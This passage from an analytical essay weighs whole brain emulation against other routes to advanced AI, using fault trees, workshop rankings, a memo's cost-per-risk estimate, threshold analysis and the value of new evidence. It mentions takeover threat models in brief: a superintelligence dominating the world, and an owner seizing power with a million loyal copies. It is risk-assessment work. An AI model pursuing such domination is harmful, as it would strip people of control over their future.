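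Barrett and Baum treat every event as either true or false and give no probabilities, because so many of the events are highly uncertain. Adding probabilities is hard because the events may not be independent. Suppose scanning has an 80% chance of success by some date, translation 50% and simulation 90%. If the three are independent, the chance of an emulation by that date is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. But a rich funder could make all three more likely at once, and a war could stop them all. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

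The structure of the tree is uncertain too. Barrett and Baum did not know whether safe goals require precautions before an AI starts improving itself, precautions while it does so, or both, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". For an emulation, the equivalent question is whether a good person's values are enough or whether somebody must also keep correcting the emulation as it changes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the copied values are unsafe and a 40% chance that later correction fails. If either safeguard is enough by itself, safety fails only if both do, which has a 12% chance. If both are necessary, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. With the same probabilities below it, the choice of gate changes the estimate almost fivefold.

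Barrett and Baum's fault tree covers only some of emulation's dangers. It models a superintelligence that dominates the world and then causes a disaster, so it leaves out an owner who seizes power with a million loyal copies. For the purposes of the model, they also assume that humanity's loss of control is not a catastrophe in itself. The case for emulation depends heavily on the order of events, which a fault tree does not show. Uploading also appears a second time in the tree, as a way to enhance people so that they can keep up with an AI and contain it. Anyone who added probabilities would have to account for uploading increasing the risk on one branch and reducing it on another.

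### What the workshop's ratings measured

When analysts have no data to fill in a tree, they usually ask experts. Participants in a January 2023 neurotechnology workshop, cited by Mineault and colleagues, rated emulation as potentially the most useful brain-based approach to AI safety and the least feasible. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (Thiergart and Norman, 2023) describes how they reached this view.

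Sixteen researchers met for two hours and sorted their ideas into six approaches, including emulation, enhancing people, studying how people form values, and using brain-computer interfaces to give an AI a reward signal. Each participant then joined a group of their choice to rank the approaches by how long they would take, how feasible they were, or how much they would help with alignment. Nobody chose the group on cost, so the organisers quickly did that ranking themselves. If the participants split evenly, only about five people worked on each of the other rankings.

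The instructions set a scale for impact and feasibility from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), although there were six approaches. Overall, the approaches that ranked higher on impact ranked lower on feasibility and would take longer. The exception was "cyborgism", which combines human and AI thinking. Participants expected it to be difficult and not to help much.

The wording of the questions matters more than the small number of participants. On impact, they ranked each approach "assuming each approach was guaranteed to be successful" and ignored how soon AGI might arrive, so emulation's high rank is a judgement about a finished emulation that arrives in time. On feasibility, they ranked emulation lowest even though they assumed that good enough neurotechnology and AI methods would be available, which removes some of its main obstacles.

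Ranks also give the order of the approaches but not the size of the gaps between them. The approach ranked first on impact might help ten times as much as the second, or only slightly more, so multiplying a rank for impact by a rank for feasibility would be meaningless. The participants ranked only positive impact, and only among uses of neurotechnology. They did not consider whether an emulated person would be safer than a language model, so their rankings are hardly evidence for the relative claim.

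In a more useful exercise, each expert would separately give probabilities, such as the chance of catastrophe if an emulation comes first during a moratorium. The experts would include people who expect emulation research to do harm. They could also forecast nearer events, such as whether anyone will have copied a trained fly's memory by 2030, so that people could later check whose judgement was good. Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting has few such settled questions, and that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions. They also want forecasts to be conditional on a decision, because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether its own policy would change that chance.

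### The memo's estimate of risk removed per dollar

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, gives a conditional estimate that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk at a rate of about 0.003 percentage points (0.3 basis points) per billion dollars.

The estimate builds on djbinder's calculation of the chance that faster research would produce emulations before a shaky moratorium collapsed. Here the moratorium begins after AGI arrives. In the table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at the memo's values. The low and high values are invented.

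| Input | Memo's value | Low and high values | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved by $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.03 to 1.8 months | 0.03 to 1.8 |
| Chance that the moratorium would have collapsed in that time | 0.3% | 0.12% to 0.9% | 0.12 to 0.9 |
| Chance that emulations are useful in principle | 10% | 0.5% to 80% | 0.015 to 2.4 |
| Chance of a moratorium if they are | 10% | 2% to 40% | 0.06 to 1.2 |
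| Risk removed if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points | 1 to 20 points | 0.03 to 0.6 |

The time saved works through the second input, so the final multiplication is

0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000003

or 0.03 basis points for $100 million, which is 0.3 per billion.

Estimates of the chance that emulations are useful vary the most because they depend on nearly everything people disagree about, from fidelity to how people behave with great power. djbinder gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could. Someone who agreed with Eth that copies of an ethical genius are the best hope for aligning superintelligence might say 80%, which would raise the estimate eightfold.

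The size of the grant matters almost as much. djbinder expects diminishing returns, with $10 million saving 0.15 months and $1 billion saving only 0.5. The smaller grant works out at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, which djbinder thinks might be good enough to fund, and the larger at 0.05, which is not. For $100 million to do as well as $10 million, the chance that emulations are useful would have to be 50%.

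The estimate leaves out any harm from the research. djbinder calculates separately that $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days and calls this negligible, but the benefit is also tiny, at 0.03 basis points. That is 0.0375 basis points for each day AGI comes forward, or about 0.14 percentage points a year. If an extra year before AGI would lower the risk by more than this, the $100 million does more harm than good. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two budgets, assuming that the time by which AGI comes forward is proportional to the budget.

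| Spending | Risk removed | AGI comes sooner by | Value of an extra year above which the spending does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.015 basis points | 0.08 days | 0.68 percentage points |
| $100 million | 0.03 basis points | 0.8 days | 0.14 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.05 basis points | 8 days | 0.02 percentage points |

These thresholds are low. If AGI carried a 20% risk, and safety work could halve that risk every five years, the first extra year before AGI would lower it by 2.6 percentage points, and all three grants would do net harm. But djbinder thinks the most likely contribution of neuroscience to AI progress is zero, and the 0.8 days is an average that includes a small chance of a larger effect. If emulation research does nothing for AI companies, even the $1 billion is poor value rather than harmful. Whether the spending does good or harm therefore depends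 on the 0.8 days, which djbinder set aside as negligible, and on the value of an extra year before AGI, which the memo does not estimate.

The estimate also counts only one way emulation research could help. It omits the benefits the research would have if a moratorium came before AGI, or if brain maps helped designers of de novo AI.

### Which values would reverse the decision

In threshold analysis, an analyst calculates how safe emulation would have to be to justify choosing it, rather than estimating how safe it is. This requires a formula but no confident estimates, since the analyst often only has to judge whether the true value is above or below that threshold.

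The project in the first worked example raised emulation's chance of coming first by 2 percentage points and brain-inspired AI's by 3, and made the world slightly more dangerous. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Quantity | Value in the example | The project lowers total risk if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from de novo AI | 0.20 | above 0.25 |
| Risk from emulation | 0.10 | no value is low enough |
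| Risk from brain-inspired AI | 0.35 | below about 0.27 |
| Emulation's gain | 2 points | above 4.5 points |
| Brain-inspired AI's gain | 3 points | below about 1.3 points |

This project would not be worthwhile even if emulation were perfectly safe, because it makes brain-inspired AI more likely, and that adds more risk than emulation could remove. Years of work on the character of emulated people would therefore not change the decision. If the project raised the chance of brain-inspired AI by only 1 percentage point, it would be worthwhile as long as emulation's risk was below 0.125.

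Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation, which Katja Grace lists in *Superintelligence 27*, fit this table well. He thinks promotion looks better to someone who is pessimistic about solving the control problem, and so sees a high risk from de novo AI, and to someone who worries less about brain-inspired AI. It also looks better if emulation and de novo AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, since a push could then do more to put emulation first.

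Two more of the conditions affect emulation's own risk: less concern about the later transition to a more powerful AI, and less concern about a world where many groups have comparable power. In the two-stage calculation, if the later transition had a risk of 0.10, emulation would be safer than direct AI with a risk of 0.20 as long as the risk during the emulation era stayed below about 0.11. A person who expects rival groups of emulations to fight a war might well put the emulation-era risk higher.

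The last condition is a preference for superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. People who want it as soon as possible, perhaps to save those now alive, have little reason to wait for brain scans, and people who would rather wait centuries have little reason to speed up work on an emulation that could build it. The table has no row for this condition because the risks it lists do not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

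A threshold for one estimate can mislead when several estimates are wrong together. The example project would still raise total risk if de novo AI's risk were 0.23, or if brain-inspired AI gained 2 points instead of 3. With both changes, it would slightly lower total risk. Analysts should therefore test plausible combinations of changes as well as single ones.

Grace also warns against brittle arguments, because Bostrom's chapter contains so many detailed lines of reasoning. If an argument for emulation depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. A long chain of plausible steps is therefore a poor reason for confidence, whether the argument is for or against emulation.

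### Ranges, and errors that both routes share

Comparing a single arrival date for each technology can hide the chance that emulation comes first. If AGI is assumed to arrive in 2028 and emulation in 2048, emulation never comes first. But if there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 and an independent 30% chance that emulation arrives by then, emulation has at least a 3% chance of coming first. The two probably aren't independent, since a moratorium could delay AGI and shift funding to emulation, while a war could delay both. The case for emulation depends entirely on these unlikely outcomes, which central estimates leave out. For a similar reason, Sandberg drew his dates at random in 2014 instead of fixing one for each technology.

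A wide range of estimates can also raise the average. Someone who thinks emulations are equally likely to have a 1% or a 50% chance of being useful should use the average, 25.5%, in the memo's calculation, even though 10% might seem a sensible compromise. This gives 0.77 basis points per billion dollars, more than twice the memo's figure.

The risk ranges for two routes can overlap even when one route is clearly safer. Suppose the risk depends mainly on how well companies guard their computers. With good security, de novo AI has a risk of 0.10 and emulation 0.05, and with bad security the figures are 0.30 and 0.15. The range for emulation, 0.05 to 0.15, overlaps with the range for de novo AI, 0.10 to 0.30. Yet emulation is half as risky in both cases, because security changes both risks by the same proportion.

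Errors of this kind also cancel out of the break-even ratio, which stays at 1.5 if all three risks change in the same proportion. If everyone has overestimated them by a factor of two, a good project would have half the estimated benefit, but a bad project would still be bad. A mistake about how reckless companies are, or how easily any software mind could take over, may therefore affect the comparison less than it affects either estimate.

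Many errors affect only one route. A hidden fault in an emulation's learning rules would not make language models more dangerous, and a new method for aligning language models might not help align emulated people. Other errors affect both routes, but unequally. For example, weak security probably matters less for the first emulations, since a thief would need thousands of chips to run one.

Suppose the ranges overlap for such unrelated reasons, with de novo AI's risk equally likely to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30 and emulation's anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. There is then a 72% chance that emulation is safer, and its average advantage is 5 percentage points. That may not be enough to justify a project. With brain-inspired AI's risk at 0.35, emulation would have to gain more than 3 points for each point that brain-inspired AI gains, twice the ratio in the original example.

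When a decision is this close, it helps to look for actions that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a new assessment, such as the arrival of AI that can complete weeks-long software projects without help. For emulation, a funder might reconsider if governments signed a moratorium, if a laboratory copied an animal's memories, or if an AI company began using an emulation laboratory's results.

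Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their values or options differ. For example, one government might be satisfied with a 72% chance that a route is safer, while another might be alarmed by the remaining risk.

### What new evidence would be worth

Evidence has practical value only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose there is a 40% chance that copies keep the original person's values, and that a large emulation project would lower total risk by 3 basis points if they do and raise it by 4 if they don't. On average the project would raise risk by 1.2 basis points, so a funder should turn it down.

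Now suppose researchers could run a small test first. With a perfect test, the funder would go ahead only when copies keep their values, for an average benefit of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 basis points. If the test gave the right answer 80% of the time, the benefit would fall to

0.4 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.48

A test with 60% accuracy would be worthless, because the project would still raise risk on average even after passing it. A test with 80% accuracy would help, but all of its benefit would be canceled if the test also helped AI companies enough to raise total risk by half a basis point.

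| Quantity | Evidence now | Observation that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that emulation comes first | Forecasts that put it decades after AGI | Whether governments agree to a moratorium and enforce it |
| Risk from de novo AI | Experiments on today's models, experts' guesses | Whether good behaviour survives as models become more capable |
| Risk from brain-inspired AI | Arguments, with no system to test | Whether designers can give an artificial agent a working social drive |
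| Emulated people's values | The behaviour of ordinary people, rulers and prisoners | How an emulated social animal changes over a whole lifetime |
| Fidelity | Worm and fly models that keep no individual's memories | A copy of a trained animal that remembers and goes on learning normally |
| Spillover | Little transfer from neuroscience to AI in recent years | Which results from emulation laboratories AI developers actually use |
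| Risk of the later transition | Early results from AI systems that do alignment research | Whether a weaker mind can align a stronger one and the result lasts |
| Speed and price | Calculations from the properties of present chips | The measured cost of running a mouse-sized model that learns |
| Harm to emulations | Philosophical argument | No agreed test exists |

Some of this evidence would cost little to gather and would give AI developers almost no help, because the work involves no new methods for building minds. Psychologists could study how well screening predicts behaviour when people gain power over others. Forecasters could ask experts the conditional questions that were not asked at the 2023 workshop.

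Researchers could also check how well tests of emulations detect faults. One group could secretly damage some existing fly models, for instance by shuffling part of the wiring or biasing a learning rule, and a second group would try to identify the damaged ones. If the testers missed serious faults in a fly, nobody should trust similar tests on a human emulation. Researchers could do this with maps that are already public, without first discovering how brains learn.

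A project proposed at the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop on emulation would go further. According to Foresight Institute, its team wanted to copy the simplest set of neurons they could, perhaps a slice of tissue or a very small organism, check that the copy had kept a memory, and then repeat this with more complex systems. The workshop awarded $2,000 towards a full experimental plan. Even a small success would be better evidence about fidelity than another emulated fly that walks, because the project would test whether a copy keeps something an individual had learned. The spillover would probably be small as long as the team used known learning rules, and would grow as the systems became more complex.

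Spillover is hard to measure because the direct way to find out whether brain data improves AI is to try it. Mineault and colleagues have done a little of this for safety reasons. They review experiments in which training image-recognition networks to match recordings from mice or monkeys made the networks harder to fool. In their own small simulation, a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. When inputs were altered to cause mistakes, a network with ordinary training was right 45% of the time, and one that also imitated the robust network's internal activity was right 62%. A standard defence that uses no brain data reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. This suggests that AI developers would gain little from brain recordings for this purpose, but the simulation did not test what they might gain from the brain's learning rules.

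Because the risk varies so much between projects, a funder needs to know what a laboratory will do. Byrnes, in a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, says that if someone announced emulation research without giving details, he would guess it was harmful, but would hold that view weakly and want to ask more questions. Useful questions include whether the work reveals learning rules, who could use the results, and which decision those results might change.

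An emulated mouse that kept its memories and aged like its littermates is the most informative item in the table, because it would settle many doubts about fidelity. It is also among the riskiest to obtain, because its makers would first have to work out how a mammal's brain learns. Tests on damaged fly models and tiny memories could come first, and if copies failed those, there would be no reason to take the risk with a mouse.
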